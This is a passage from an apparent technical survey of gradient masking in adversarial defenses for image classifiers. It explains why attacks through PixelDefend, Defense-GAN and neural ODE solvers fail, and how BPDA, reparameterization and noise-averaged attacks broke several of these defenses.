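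*Rollout Scheduling for Chaotic Neural ODEs* (2026) measured the same growth in other systems by comparing gradient sizes with the instability accumulated over each stretch of a simulation. For each increase in instability large enough to multiply a small error by $e \approx 2.7$, the logarithm of the 95th-percentile gradient norm rose by 1.04 on Lorenz-63, a three-variable weather model, and by 1.12 and 0.55 on two larger systems. Median gradients grew more slowly, so accumulated instability is a poor predictor of the gradient at any one input. *Data-driven Random-feature Approximation of Koopman Generators of Nonlinear Continuous-time Systems* (2026) also found exploding gradients in a network trained on Lorenz-63. It attributes them to the dynamics, not the numerical solver, so a more accurate solver would not remove them.

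An approximate gradient can work better than an exact one when a computation is repeated many times. *Massive Redundancy in Gradient Transport Enables Sparse Online Learning* (2026) trained small recurrent networks on Lorenz dynamics. With the exact derivative, training diverged in two of five runs, and the average error was 0.036. With an approximation that passed on only part of the Jacobian, all five runs were consistent, and the average error was 0.015. A much cruder approximation had the lowest error on the Lorenz data, 0.0025, but on a non-chaotic task its error was about ten times that of the partial Jacobian. The evidence is limited because it comes from five runs on small networks and tested training rather than attacks, but the same trade-off explains why an attacker might replace a correct backward pass with a simpler one.

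A computation can be long without being chaotic. If every step applies the same matrix $A$ and adds an input, the product of Jacobians is a power of $A$, whatever the states are. *Parallel-in-Time Training of Recurrent Neural Networks for Dynamical Systems Reconstruction* (2026) uses this to show that such linear models cannot have chaotic gradient explosion. Their gradients can still vanish or explode, but they change direction from one input to the next only if the loss or a nonlinear layer elsewhere in the model causes it.

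### A few directions take over

A stable loop can also give a poor direction, because a long product of Jacobians usually stretches some directions far more than others. Write the whole product as $J = \sum_i s_i u_i v_i^\top$, where $s_1 \ge s_2 \ge \dots$ are its singular values, $v_i$ are perpendicular directions at the input, and $u_i$ are the matching directions at the output. The input gradient is then

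$$\nabla_x L = J^\top \nabla\ell = \sum_i s_i\,(u_i^\top \nabla\ell)\,v_i.$$

If $s_1$ is far larger than the others, the sum is almost entirely a multiple of $v_1$, unless $\nabla\ell$ is nearly perpendicular to $u_1$. Changing the loss or the target class changes $\nabla\ell$, but the attack still moves along the same line, forward or backward.

Haas, Gatine and colleagues (2026), in *Why Deep Jacobian Spectra Separate*, prove that for products of random layers the ratio $s_{i+1}/s_i$ goes to zero as depth increases. For $L$ random Gaussian layers, each $n$ units wide and with no nonlinearity, their formula gives approximately

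$$\frac{s_i}{s_1} \approx \left(\frac{n-i+1}{n}\right)^{L/2}.$$

With 128 units, 17 of the 128 singular values are within a factor of 1,000 of the largest after 100 layers, and only 2 are after 1,000 layers. The formula omits corrections for finite depth and applies to untrained networks. After training on handwritten digits, a 10-layer version of the model had singular values in two clusters, so several directions can persist together.

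*Gradient Flossing* (Engelken, 2023) relates this separation to Lyapunov exponents. Each singular direction has an exponent $\lambda_i$, and after $t$ steps the ratio of the first singular value to the $m$-th is about $\exp((\lambda_1-\lambda_m)t)$. Engelken measured such ratios directly in recurrent networks, which required 256-bit numbers, and the measurements matched the formula well. Once the ratio passes about $10^7$, 32-bit rounding erases the weaker direction.

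If the whole computation were linear, the dominance of $v_1$ would do little harm, because moving along $v_1$ really would change the output most. It does harm when the strong response lasts only a short distance. Take two input values $x_1$ and $x_2$ and the loss

$$L = 0.01\sin\bigl(1000(x_1+x_2)\bigr) + (x_1 - x_2).$$

Changing only the sum $x_1+x_2$ changes the loss by at most 0.02, while raising $x_1$ by 0.03 and lowering $x_2$ by 0.03 increases the loss by 0.06. But the derivatives with respect to $x_1$ and $x_2$ are $10c+1$ and $10c-1$, where $c = \cos(1000(x_1+x_2))$, and they have the same sign at about 94% of points. At those points, PGD moves both values in the same direction instead of in the opposite directions that would increase the loss more.

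*Correlation flow governs learning at criticality* (2026) explains that well-behaved gradients in every direction require dynamical isometry, which means that all singular values of the product of the layers' Jacobians stay close to 1. Keeping the average singular value of each layer near 1 is not enough. Designers of deep networks can get close to dynamical isometry by starting from orthogonal weight matrices, which preserve length.

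### Gradients at neighboring inputs decorrelate

PGD also needs the gradient at one iterate to resemble the gradient at the next, or its steps undo one another. In *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) studied how this resemblance falls with depth in networks of rectified linear units. They first computed the derivatives of networks that take a single number as input, at 256 evenly spaced points between −2 and 2. The derivative changed gradually from point to point with one hidden layer, but looked like white noise with 24. The derivative of a 50-layer residual network had visibly more structure.

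Balduzzi and colleagues explain why gradients at different inputs become less correlated with depth by counting paths. In a ReLU network without skip connections, the gradient is a sum over paths from input to output, and a path contributes the product of its weights only if every unit on it is active. Two inputs share a contribution only if the path is active for both. The researchers assume that half the units in a layer are active for each input and a quarter for both, so each layer halves the fraction of one input's active paths that are also active for the other. The two gradients then have correlation $1/2^L$ after $L$ layers. In a residual network, the skip connection is always active, so each layer multiplies the gradient's variance by 2 and the covariance between the two inputs' gradients by 3/2, which gives a correlation of $(3/4)^L$.

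Batch normalization, a common type of normalization layer, slows the decay much further. So does multiplying each residual branch by a small constant $\beta$.

| Network at initialization | Correlation after $L$ layers | At 100 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | $1/2^L$ | $8 \times 10^{-31}$ |
| Residual, no batch normalization | $(3/4)^L$ | $3 \times 10^{-13}$ |
| Residual, batch normalization, $\beta = 1$ | roughly $1/(\beta\sqrt{L})$ | 0.1 |
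| Residual, batch normalization, $\beta = 0.1$ | roughly $1/(\beta\sqrt{L})$ | 0.7 |

These rates describe typical pairs of inputs, but successive PGD iterates are much closer together and activate mostly the same units. If a proportion $q$ of the active units in each layer stays active after a step, the same path count gives a correlation of $q^L$. With $q = 0.99$, the correlation is 0.37 after 100 plain layers and about $2 \times 10^{-9}$ after 2,000. Small steps can therefore keep an attack reliable on a plain network of ordinary depth, but not on a very long chain.

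The theory also assumes random weights, and Balduzzi and colleagues expect shattering to decrease during training. Their strongest evidence that shattering matters in practice comes from plain networks whose initial weights make them behave linearly at the start of training, which prevents shattering at that point. At depths of up to 198 layers, these networks were about as accurate on CIFAR-10 as residual networks, while plain networks with standard initial weights got steadily worse as depth increased.

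Gradient directions can be unstable in shallow networks too. *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (2026) compared six-layer CIFAR-10 classifiers trained by supervised learning and by reinforcement learning. On the classifiers trained by reinforcement learning, PGD's direction was less consistent from step to step, and the gradient norm was about 0.1 instead of 0.6. The paper treats this instability as a source of robustness. The instability explains why PGD has trouble, but gradient masking would be expected to produce the same measurements, so they cannot show that harmful inputs are rare.

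### Wrong, noisy and uninformative gradients

A wrong gradient differs from the true derivative of the function the model computes. A rounding operation, a faulty backward pass or an inaccurate solver can cause this. The tester can find the error by changing the input very slightly and comparing the change in output with the change the gradient predicts. The tester can then correct the backward pass or, where no useful derivative exists, use BPDA to differentiate a smooth substitute.

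A noisy gradient is correct for one set of random draws but changes when the defense draws again. Computing the gradient twice at the same input reveals the noise, and EOT reduces it by averaging. If an unstable loop doubles the size of the gradients at each step, each additional step quadruples the number of samples needed to keep the same error. When a defense reads the input at every step, its gradient is the sum of the sensitivities from all the steps. *Large Distant Gradients Need Not Be Reliable* (2026) models this kind of sum as a consistent part plus random noise. If each step amplifies what came before, both parts eventually grow at the same rate, so a larger gradient is no more reliable.

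A correct but uninformative gradient passes both checks. In the logistic example, very small changes to the input always give a slope of 278, matching the chain rule, but the average slope over a full PGD step is −51. Higher precision or more samples of the same gradient cannot help, because there is no error to remove. The attacker has to change the step or the search. Smaller steps are the simplest option when the nearest peak is high enough. Athalye and colleagues note that BPDA can also provide a more useful gradient than the true one for a network that is already differentiable.

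Metz and colleagues recommend another option, which is to smooth the loss by averaging it over random changes to the input. The attacker can estimate the slope of the smoothed loss from outputs alone:

$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}_u\,L(x+\sigma u) = \frac{1}{\sigma}\,\mathbb{E}_u\bigl[L(x+\sigma u)\,u\bigr],$$

where $u$ is standard Gaussian noise and $\sigma$ sets the amount of smoothing. Averaging the exact gradients at the same random points would give the same answer in the limit, but with an error that grows with the gradients. On the eight-step logistic map near 0.3, with $\sigma = 8/255$ and outputs measured relative to their mean, averaging exact gradients takes about 300 times as many samples for the same accuracy. The estimate from outputs gets worse as the number of input values rises, which is a serious cost for images. Smoothing also helps only if the loss has some broader trend. The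 logistic map has none at this scale, so its smoothed slope is almost zero and random draws are the better search.

A single defense can have more than one of these faults. Stochastic activation pruning, a defense in the 2018 survey, randomly switches off units inside the network. Athalye and colleagues averaged ten gradients per step to handle the randomness, and they also had to repair a backward pass that divided by numbers very close to zero. With both changes, their attack reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 0% at a budget of 0.031.

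## Defenses that run an optimization loop: PixelDefend and Defense-GAN

PixelDefend and Defense-GAN each run a loop that uses a generative model, a network trained to imitate a set of images, to find a more typical image close to the input. The search takes hundreds or thousands of sequential steps, and both papers cite the difficulty of differentiating through them as a reason to expect robustness.

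### PixelDefend's greedy search

Song, Nowozin and colleagues (2017), in *PixelDefend*, started from the hypothesis that adversarial examples fool classifiers because they are improbable under the distribution that produced the training images. They estimated this probability with a PixelCNN, a generative model that works through an image's color values in a fixed order. At each position it gives a probability for each of the 256 possible values, based on the values at earlier positions. The probability of the whole image is the product

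$$p(X) = \prod_i p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1}).$$

PixelDefend aims to return the most probable image that differs from the input by at most $\epsilon_{\text{defend}}$ in any color value. An exact search is intractable, and when Song and colleagues tried a standard gradient-based optimizer, most runs made the image less probable. PixelDefend therefore chooses one value at a time and never revisits a choice. At each position it computes the probabilities of the 256 possible values given its earlier choices, discards the values more than $\epsilon_{\text{defend}}$ away from the input's value, and keeps the most probable of the rest. A CIFAR-10 image takes 3,072 such choices, and each can depend on all the earlier ones.

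For CIFAR-10, Song and colleagues set $\epsilon_{\text{defend}}$ to 16, twice the attack budget of 8. With an attack budget of 8, the strongest of their five attacks reduced an undefended residual network to 0% accuracy, while the same network with PixelDefend kept 46%. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, point out that the strongest attack was a transfer attack using perturbations computed on the undefended network.

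### Why its designers dismissed an end-to-end attack

Song and colleagues tried to attack the purifier and the classifier together. They unrolled a differentiable version of the purification and applied the basic iterative method, an early form of PGD. The gradients vanished, and the attack returned images identical to the originals. Because this method uses only the gradient's signs, however small the gradient, the unchanged images suggest that practically every entry was exactly zero. The attack took about ten hours per 100 images on one graphics card, so the full test set of 10,000 would take about 42 days.

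They had two more reasons to expect such adversarial examples to be hard to find. Their optimizer's failure suggested that the PixelCNN's probability surface was too rugged for gradient methods. They had also trained the PixelCNN and the classifier separately, so they expected few perturbations to both raise an image's probability and fool the classifier. They still promised to release their code and invited others to attack the defense.

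Uesato and colleagues found evidence against both reasons. Gradient descent did raise an image's probability once they used a PixelCNN that outputs a continuous distribution over color values instead of 256 separate probabilities. They also ran PGD on an objective that included both misclassification and high probability. A detector that flagged improbable images had caught 99.7% of ordinary adversarial examples, with false alarms on 1% of natural images, but it caught none of the new ones, which were more probable than the natural images they came from. Scoring an image takes only one pass through a PixelCNN, so this attack did not have to backpropagate through thousands of sequential choices.

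### BPDA: the real loop forward, the identity backward

Let $g$ be the purifier and $\ell(u)$ the loss when the classifier receives the image $u$. The loss of the whole system is $\ell(g(x))$, and the chain rule gives

$$\nabla_x\, \ell(g(x)) = J_g(x)^{\top}\, \nabla \ell(u)\big|_{u=g(x)}.$$

The last factor needs only a backward pass through the classifier. The trouble is in $J_g$, the Jacobian of the whole purification. But a purifier should return an image close to its input, so $g(x) \approx x$, and the Jacobian of the function that returns $x$ unchanged is the identity matrix $I$. Athalye and colleagues used $I$ in place of $J_g$, which leaves

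$$\nabla_x\, \ell(g(x)) \approx \nabla \ell(u)\big|_{u=g(x)}.$$

At each step of the attack, the tester purifies the current image with the real PixelDefend and computes the classifier's gradient at the purified image. The tester then uses this gradient to update the unpurified image and clips the result to the perturbation budget. PixelDefend processes about 3.6 images per second, so purifying the images for a 100-step attack on the full test set takes about 77 hours.

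The real purifier has to stay in the forward pass. If the tester replaces it with the identity there too, the attack targets the undefended classifier, and Athalye and colleagues found that such an attack does not work against PixelDefend.

Whether the backward approximation works depends on how the purifier responds to a step. Write $g(x) = x + r(x)$, where $r(x)$ is the correction that the purifier adds. A step $\delta$ then changes the loss by approximately

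$$\nabla \ell(g(x))^{\top}\bigl(\delta + r(x+\delta) - r(x)\bigr).$$

BPDA ignores the change in $r$, which is harmless if the purifier removes, say, 70% of every perturbation, because the true gradient is then 0.3 times the approximate one and has the same signs. If the purifier removed every perturbation completely, the change in $r$ would cancel $\delta$ and the attack would make no progress. If it overcorrected, the attack's steps would lower the loss.

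The condition $g(x) \approx x$ therefore doesn't guarantee that the attack will succeed. PixelDefend may change each color value by up to 16, which is enough to undo any perturbation of up to 8. The approximation is useful only if some well-chosen perturbations survive the defense, and the tester has to run the attack to find out whether they do.

BPDA can work even where the exact derivative is zero. Suppose a purifier rounds every color value to the nearest multiple of 4. If PGD raises a value from 100 in steps of 1, the purified value is still 100 after the first step but becomes 104 by the third, when the input is 103. The approximate gradient keeps moving the input in the same direction until the output changes. Individual steps can still be wrong, and Athalye and colleagues note that BPDA often needs more iterations than an attack with exact gradients. Later work on diffusion purification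 compared approximate and exact gradients.

BPDA reduced accuracy under PixelDefend to 9% at a budget of 0.031, compared with the claimed 46%. The classifier had 95% accuracy on unaltered images. Athalye and colleagues also put PixelDefend in front of an adversarially trained classifier and found the combination no more robust than the classifier alone.

Uesato and colleagues reached nearly the same figure without backpropagation, reducing accuracy from 75% to 10% at a budget of 8. Their attack, SPSA, estimates the gradient from outputs alone. It adds and subtracts small random patterns and compares the resulting losses. Their version of PixelDefend used gradient descent instead of the greedy search, which may explain why it started above 46%. They also warn that the attack takes a lot of computation, so a longer search might find more adversarial examples.

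### Defense-GAN's inner descent

Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa (2018), in *Defense-GAN*, used a different kind of generative model, a generative adversarial network (GAN). Its generator $G$ turns a short list of numbers $z$, called a latent code, into an image. Training pits the generator against a second network that learns to tell generated images from real ones. To classify an image $x$, Defense-GAN looks for the code whose image is closest to it:

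$$\min_z\; E(z), \qquad E(z) = \|G(z) - x\|_2^2.$$

Defense-GAN starts from 10 random codes and takes 200 steps of gradient descent from each. The classifier then receives the closest reconstruction instead of $x$. Samangouei and colleagues expected the generator to reproduce a natural image well but not an adversarial perturbation, because the generator was trained only on unperturbed images.

The Defense-GAN paper credits the loop with much of the protection, since an attacker would have to carry the gradient back through all 200 steps. On MNIST handwritten digits, one classifier's accuracy under white-box FGSM was 98.8% with 200 steps and 94.7% with 25. The paper concludes that a longer loop makes the defense more robust.

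Other results in the same paper suggest that the white-box attack was weak. FGSM examples made on substitute models, at the same budget of 0.3, reduced the same classifier to between 91% and 93%. A white-box attacker could use those examples too, so a good white-box attack should not leave higher accuracy. Samangouei and colleagues also varied the length of the loop on another classifier, with these results:

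| Steps in the loop | Accuracy on unaltered digits | Accuracy on transferred FGSM examples |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 92.7% | 79.6% |
| 200 | 98.6% | 92.1% |
| 400 | 98.7% | 93.3% |
| 1,600 | 99.6% | 90.8% |

With 25 steps, the reconstructions were poor enough to cause errors even without an attack, which probably explains part of the difference between 94.7% and 98.8%. Accuracy on the transferred examples also fell when the loop ran for 1,600 steps because, according to Samangouei and colleagues, a long loop starts to reproduce some of the perturbation.

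The clearest sign of trouble was the low success rate of Carlini and Wagner's $\ell_2$ attack, which Samangouei and colleagues ran through the unrolled loop with no limit on the size of the perturbation. With no limit, an attacker could replace a 3 with a picture of an 8, so a working attack should succeed almost every time. According to Athalye and colleagues, this attack caused misclassification on only 30% of inputs for the most vulnerable model and under 5% for the strongest. The MNIST error rates in the Defense-GAN paper are even lower, between 1.1% and 8.4%.

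Athalye and colleagues concluded that unrolling the descent breaks the gradients. The attack's search settings could in principle explain its weak result against the defense, since it ran for only 100 steps with a fixed weight on the distance penalty. But the same attack produced error rates of 86% to 97% on undefended classifiers.

The loop's derivative shows how this could happen. With step size $\eta$, each update is $z_{k+1} = z_k - \eta\nabla E(z_k)$. Differentiating with respect to the image gives

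$$\frac{dz_{k+1}}{dx} = (I - \eta H_k)\frac{dz_k}{dx} + 2\eta\, J_G(z_k)^{\top},$$

where $H_k$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $E$ at $z_k$. The factor $I - \eta H_k$ can shrink or stretch vectors, as in any descent loop, but here the image also enters the calculation at every step, which adds the last term. The most recent contributions therefore survive even if the early ones fade, so the gradient need not vanish. If the early ones grow by a factor of 1.1 per step instead, the contribution from the first of 200 steps is about 170 million times larger by the end. The choice among 10 reconstructions adds jumps, because a small change to the image can make a different one the closest. The attack results alone cannot show which of these problems was responsible.

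### Reparameterization: searching over latent codes

Athalye and colleagues avoided the loop by changing the variable that the attack adjusts. Suppose there is a differentiable function $h$ whose outputs the purifier leaves unchanged:

$$g(h(z)) = h(z) \quad \text{for all } z.$$

If the attacker considers only inputs of the form $x' = h(z)$, the loss of the defended system is $\ell(g(h(z))) = \ell(h(z))$. Its gradient with respect to $z$ is

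$$\nabla_z\, \ell(h(z)) = J_h(z)^{\top}\, \nabla \ell(u)\big|_{u=h(z)},$$

which doesn't involve $g$ at all. This is exact, unlike BPDA, but the attacker can search only among the outputs of $h$.

For Defense-GAN, the obvious choice is $h = G$. A perfect projection would return any generated image unchanged, because no other generated image could be closer to it. The attacker therefore looks for a code whose image is close to the original $x$ but fools the classifier, by minimizing

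$$\|G(z) - x\|_2^2 + c\,\ell_{\text{adv}}(G(z)),$$

where $\ell_{\text{adv}}$ falls as the classifier gets closer to a mistake. Each gradient passes through the generator and the classifier once. Athalye and colleagues started from the code that best reconstructed $x$ and ran 50,000 iterations, which took less than a minute per image.

The search succeeded on every image. With pixel values from 0 to 1, the average $\ell_2$ distance from the original was about 2.1, compared with 1.45 for an undefended classifier. Even a perfect projection would therefore make adversarial examples only moderately harder to find.

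But these images did not fool the real Defense-GAN. Its loop starts from random codes, not the attacker's, and usually stops at a slightly different image, so the condition $g(G(z)) = G(z)$ fails. This error can be large. When Samangouei and colleagues ran 100 steps from a single starting code, accuracy on unaltered digits was 70%, compared with 98% from ten codes. The error can easily move an adversarial image that is close to the classifier's decision boundary back to the correct side.

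### From 55% to 3% on the real defense

Athalye and colleagues then attacked the real loop with BPDA, again using the identity in the backward pass. The attack reduced accuracy to 55% at a normalized distortion of 0.0051, which corresponds to an $\ell_2$ distance of 4.0. Turning 16 of the 784 pixels from black to white produces the same distance.

The identity is probably a poorer substitute here than it was for PixelDefend. Near the generator's images, the Jacobian of an accurate projection is approximately a matrix $P$ that keeps only the changes the generator can produce. If $v$ is the classifier's gradient, a small step along $v$ raises the loss in proportion to $v^\top P v = \|Pv\|^2$. This is never negative, but the projection may remove much of the step. If the generator had 100 latent numbers and $v$ pointed in a random direction, only about 36% of the step's length would remain.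 The real loop's random errors add to the difficulty.

The 55% was therefore only an upper bound. The inaccurate projection might have been protecting those images, or BPDA might have missed adversarial examples that a better attack would find. Jalal, Ilyas and colleagues (2017), in *The Robust Manifold Defense*, settled this for MNIST in a 2019 revision of their paper. They returned to searching over latent codes but allowed for the loop's errors by adding noise to the generated image:

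$$\max_z\; \mathbb{E}_\tau\, m\!\left(G(z) + \sigma\frac{\tau}{\|\tau\|_2}\right) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|G(z)-x\|_2 \le 4.0.$$

Here $m$ is the highest wrong-class logit minus the correct one, $\tau$ is Gaussian noise, and $\sigma$ sets the noise's length. Following EOT, the attack averages over 100 noise draws at each step. It therefore favors images whose neighbors are also misclassified, so the result is more likely to stay misclassified when the loop returns a nearby image. The method never differentiates the loop and does not need $g(G(z))$ to equal $G(z)$ exactly.

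With $\sigma = 0.5$, this attack reduced the real defense to 3% accuracy on the 10,000 test digits. Jalal and colleagues used the same distance limit and loop settings as Athalye and colleagues, including 20,000 descent steps. At least 52 of the 55 points therefore came from the weakness of the BPDA attack.

With the original 200 steps, reconstructions varied more from run to run, so Jalal and colleagues tried six noise lengths between 1 and 3.5 for each image. Accuracy fell to 5%. This figure may be slightly too low because the loop is random, and taking the best of several attempts per image can count a chance misclassification as a successful attack. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) still credits Jalal and colleagues with breaking Defense-GAN.

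These attacks do not show how much accuracy Defense-GAN would keep at smaller distances. A limit of 4.0 is large for MNIST, and Jalal and colleagues used 1.5 when they trained their own robust classifiers. In the perfect-projection experiment, the average distance rose from 1.45 to 2.1, which suggests that the defense may offer some protection at small distances. Measuring that protection would require running the noise-averaged attack with smaller limits.

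## Models defined by solvers: neural ODEs and equilibrium models

Some image classifiers have no fixed number of layers. A neural ordinary differential equation (neural ODE) specifies how a hidden state changes over time, and a deep equilibrium model specifies a state that one layer leaves unchanged. In both cases, a numerical solver computes the state, and the number of steps is determined as it runs. This loop is part of the classifier itself, unlike the loops that PixelDefend and Defense-GAN run before an ordinary classifier. To save memory, programs often compute the gradient by solving a separate equation instead of backpropagating through the solver's steps. The result can be the derivative of a different function from the one the forward pass computed.

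### The adjoint method

A residual block adds a correction to its input. If each block covers only a short time $\eta$, the update is $h(t+\eta) = h(t) + \eta f(h(t), t)$, and as $\eta$ shrinks to zero it becomes the forward equation of a neural ODE:

$$\frac{dh}{dt} = f(h(t), t), \qquad h(0) = x.$$

The state at the end time $T$, called the time horizon, goes to a final classification layer. Euler's method, the simplest solver, takes fixed steps of size $\eta$, and with $\eta = 1$ it turns the model back into a residual network.

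Let $a(t)$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to $h(t)$, and let $J(t)$ be the Jacobian of $f$ with respect to the state. One short step has the Jacobian $I + \eta J(t)$, so the chain rule gives $a(t) = (I + \eta J(t))^\top a(t+\eta)$. Rearranging and letting $\eta$ shrink to zero gives the adjoint equation:

$$\frac{da}{dt} = -J(t)^\top a(t), \qquad a(T) = \nabla \ell(h(T)).$$

Solving the adjoint equation backward from $T$ to 0 gives $a(0)$, the input gradient. Each step requires $J(t)$, which depends on $h(t)$. In its basic form, the adjoint method stores only $h(T)$ and recovers the earlier states by running the forward equation in reverse, so its memory use does not grow with the number of steps.

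The adjoint equation gives the exact gradient of the exact solution. The classifier, however, labels images using the solver's approximate solution.

### One model, three slopes

An adaptive solver computes two estimates at each step, one more accurate than the other, and uses the difference to judge the error. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness of Stabilized NeuralODEs Might be from Obfuscated Gradients*, describe the rule. For a state that is a single number, it is

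$$\text{err} = \frac{|y_1 - \hat{y}_1|}{\text{tol} + \text{tol}\cdot\max(|y_0|, |y_1|)},$$

where $y_0$ is the state before the step, $y_1$ and $\hat{y}_1$ are the two estimates of the state after it, and tol is the error tolerance. The solver accepts the step if err is at most 1. Otherwise it tries a shorter one. For adaptive Heun, a second-order solver, a typical choice is to multiply the step size by $0.9/\sqrt{\text{err}}$.

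For the equation $dh/dt = -3h$ with starting value $x$, the exact output after running from time 0 to 1 is $e^{-3}x$, or about $0.05x$. An adaptive Heun solver with a tolerance of 0.1 that first attempts one step across the whole interval computes two estimates, $2.5x$ and $-2x$. When $x$ is between 0 and about 0.0235, the absolute difference between them is small enough that the solver accepts the step and returns $2.5x$. For a slightly larger $x$, it rejects the step, takes one of about 0.9 and another of about 0.1, and returns about $1.45x$. Raising $x$ past 0.0235 makes the output drop from 0.059 to 0.034, although the exact solution rises.

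Just above that threshold, solving the adjoint equation accurately gives a slope of 0.05. Backpropagating through the solver's arithmetic gives 1.45 if the program treats the step sizes as constants. But the step sizes also depend on $x$. A larger $x$ shortens the first step, which lowers the output by more than the direct effect raises it, so the actual slope is about −1.9. An attack that used either of the first two slopes would move $x$ in the wrong direction.

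The adjoint method can also evaluate its equation at states that the forward pass never visited. In this example, the forward equation shrinks differences by a factor of 20, so running it in reverse magnifies errors by the same factor. Starting from the returned output of 0.059, an exact reverse solution arrives at an input of 1.18 instead of 0.0235. This error doesn't affect the gradient here because the Jacobian is −3 everywhere, but in a nonlinear model the method would use Jacobians from the wrong states. Designers of robust neural ODEs want the forward equation to shrink perturbations, but the more it shrinks them, the less reliable the reverse solution becomes. Checkpointing limits the error by storing some of the forward states.

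### A stabilized neural ODE under attack

Huang and colleagues designed a neural ODE to be stable and then investigated why it looked so robust. Their block couples two states, $x$ and $z$:

$$\frac{dz}{dt} = \sigma(Wx - \gamma z), \qquad \frac{dx}{dt} = \sigma(-W^\top z - \gamma x).$$

Here $\sigma$ is an increasing nonlinear function and $\gamma$ is a small damping constant. Without $\sigma$ and $\gamma$, the opposite signs of $W$ and $W^\top$ would make the block preserve the length of any perturbation. Huang and colleagues prove that a sufficiently small change to the input causes only a small change in the output, however long the block runs. The theorem does not specify how small the input change must be, so it does not guarantee robustness to perturbations of up to 8/255.

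A ten-layer residual network with its first layer replaced by the new block was trained on CIFAR-10 without adversarial examples, using the adaptive solver DOPRI5 with a tolerance of 0.1. It had 91.57% clean accuracy and 62.35% accuracy under 20 steps of PGD at a budget of 0.031. The same residual network without the block, trained with TRADES, a form of adversarial training, had 76.29% and 45.24%.

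Other attacks removed this advantage. Carlini and Wagner's attack reduced the ODE model's accuracy to 0%, and the gradient-free SPSA attack reduced it to 11.68%. The TRADES network kept 39.77% and 65.97%, respectively. SPSA was much weaker than PGD on the TRADES network, as expected of an attack that has to estimate gradients. Its success on the ODE model shows that PGD had missed most of that model's adversarial examples.

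To find the cause, Huang and colleagues put the block into a larger residual network and changed the solver. They also tested a neural ODE without the stabilizing design. The table shows some of the results.

| Model | Solver | Tolerance | Clean | PGD, 20 steps | PGD, 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stabilized block | Euler, fixed steps | – | 94.41% | 0% | 0% |
| Stabilized block | Runge–Kutta 4, fixed steps | – | 92.06% | 0% | 0% |
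| Stabilized block | Adaptive Heun | 0.1 | 92.42% | 61.16% | 55.84% |
| Stabilized block | Bosh3, adaptive | 0.1 | 92.85% | 66.00% | 52.84% |
| Stabilized block | DOPRI5, adaptive | 0.1 | 94.22% | 71.20% | 63.20% |
| Stabilized block | DOPRI5, adaptive | 0.001 | 94.32% | 63.87% | 46.20% |
| Plain neural ODE | Euler, fixed steps | – | 87.04% | 0% | 0% |
| Plain neural ODE | DOPRI5, adaptive | 0.1 | 87.41% | 42.69% | 13.14% |
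| Plain neural ODE | DOPRI5, adaptive | 0.001 | 87.54% | 36.19% | 7.75% |

PGD broke every model with fixed steps but none of the stabilized models with adaptive steps, so the stabilizing design alone did not protect against PGD. Huang and colleagues also recorded changes in the solver's steps during an attack on the plain neural ODE. With a tolerance of 0.1, DOPRI5's first step ended at time 0.262 at the start of the attack and at 0.244 after 1,000 PGD iterations. With a tolerance of 0.001, the end of the first step moved only from 0.097 to 0.094, but the solver had added an extra step by the end of the attack.

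The tolerance explains little of the effect. Making it 100 times stricter lowered DOPRI5's accuracy under 20-step PGD by only about seven points, and Bosh3's accuracy was slightly higher at a tolerance of 0.01 than at 0.1. Huang and colleagues trained a separate network for each setting, so the comparison mixes the solver's effect on the attack with its effect on training. They do not say whether the attacks used adjoint gradients or direct backpropagation.

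Both successful attacks also replaced cross-entropy with a difference of logits, so part of PGD's failure may have come from a saturated loss. Carlini and Wagner's attack also needs gradients through the adaptive solver, and it still reached 0%, so those gradients must have been of some use. Running PGD with a logit loss on one of the trained networks would separate the effect of the loss from that of the solver. The results establish that masking occurred, but not how much of it the solver caused.

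### Does a longer time horizon explain the robustness?

Chu, Wei and colleagues (2022) reject the masking explanation in *Improving Neural ODEs via Knowledge Distillation* and argue that neural ODEs are robust because of a long time horizon. On CIFAR-10, a neural ODE with a horizon of 1 was less robust than a residual network, although it used DOPRI5. With knowledge distillation, which here trained the neural ODE to match a residual network's output probabilities, the horizon-1 model resisted attacks up to a budget of 8/255, and a model with a horizon of 100 resisted them up to 20/255. Without distillation, a model with a horizon of 500 kept 25.07% accuracy under PGD at 8/255 and 20.24% at 20/255.

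The weak result at a horizon of 1 shows that an adaptive solver does not always stop PGD, which is a fair objection, but the other results fit masking equally well. The solver generally takes more steps over a longer horizon, so the gradient passes through a longer chain. Chu and colleagues used only PGD and a variant with momentum, and did not try a gradient-free attack or a fixed-step solver. Distillation may also have contributed to the masking. The students learned partly from probabilities computed at temperatures of 3 to 20, which resembles the defensive distillation that made the cross-entropy gradient vanish.

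An earlier paper from the same group provides evidence against the horizon explanation. In *Towards Natural Robustness Against Adversarial Examples*, Chu, Wei and Zhao (2020) tested what appears to be the same horizon-500 model, with the same clean accuracy of 69.94%. Its accuracy under PGD at 8/255 was 59.15%, compared with 25.07% in the 2022 paper. The 2020 attack took 40 steps of size 0.01, while the 2022 attack took 10 steps of about 0.004. The attack with fewer and shorter steps lowered accuracy about four times as much, which suggests that the gradient was a useful guide only over very short distances. In the 2020 paper, accuracy under the single-step FGSM attack also stayed between 60.65% and 60.70% as the budget rose from 8/255 to 20/255.

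The paper's MNIST results contain a clearer sign of masking. With pixel values from 0 to 1, a budget of 0.5 lets the attacker turn every image into the same uniform gray. The classifier must then give every image the same label, so its accuracy can be at most about 11%, the share of the most common digit in the test set. A neural ODE with a horizon of 100 kept 75.23% accuracy under PGD at this budget, so PGD must have missed existing adversarial examples for more than 60% of the test images.

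The 2020 paper also used Boundary Attack, which starts from a heavily altered image that the model misclassifies and moves it closer to the original, using only the predicted labels. Chu and colleagues acknowledge that the neural ODE seems to fail against this attack on CIFAR-10. The attack had almost no effect on MNIST, but it used only 1,000 queries. A longer horizon could still provide some real robustness, though measuring it would require attacks that do not depend on the solver's gradients.

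### SODEF with and without the adjoint method

SODEF, a defense from 2021, uses an ODE block that pulls nearby states toward stable equilibrium points, so a slightly altered image should end up close to the same point as the original. SODEF's designers attacked it with gradients from the adjoint method.

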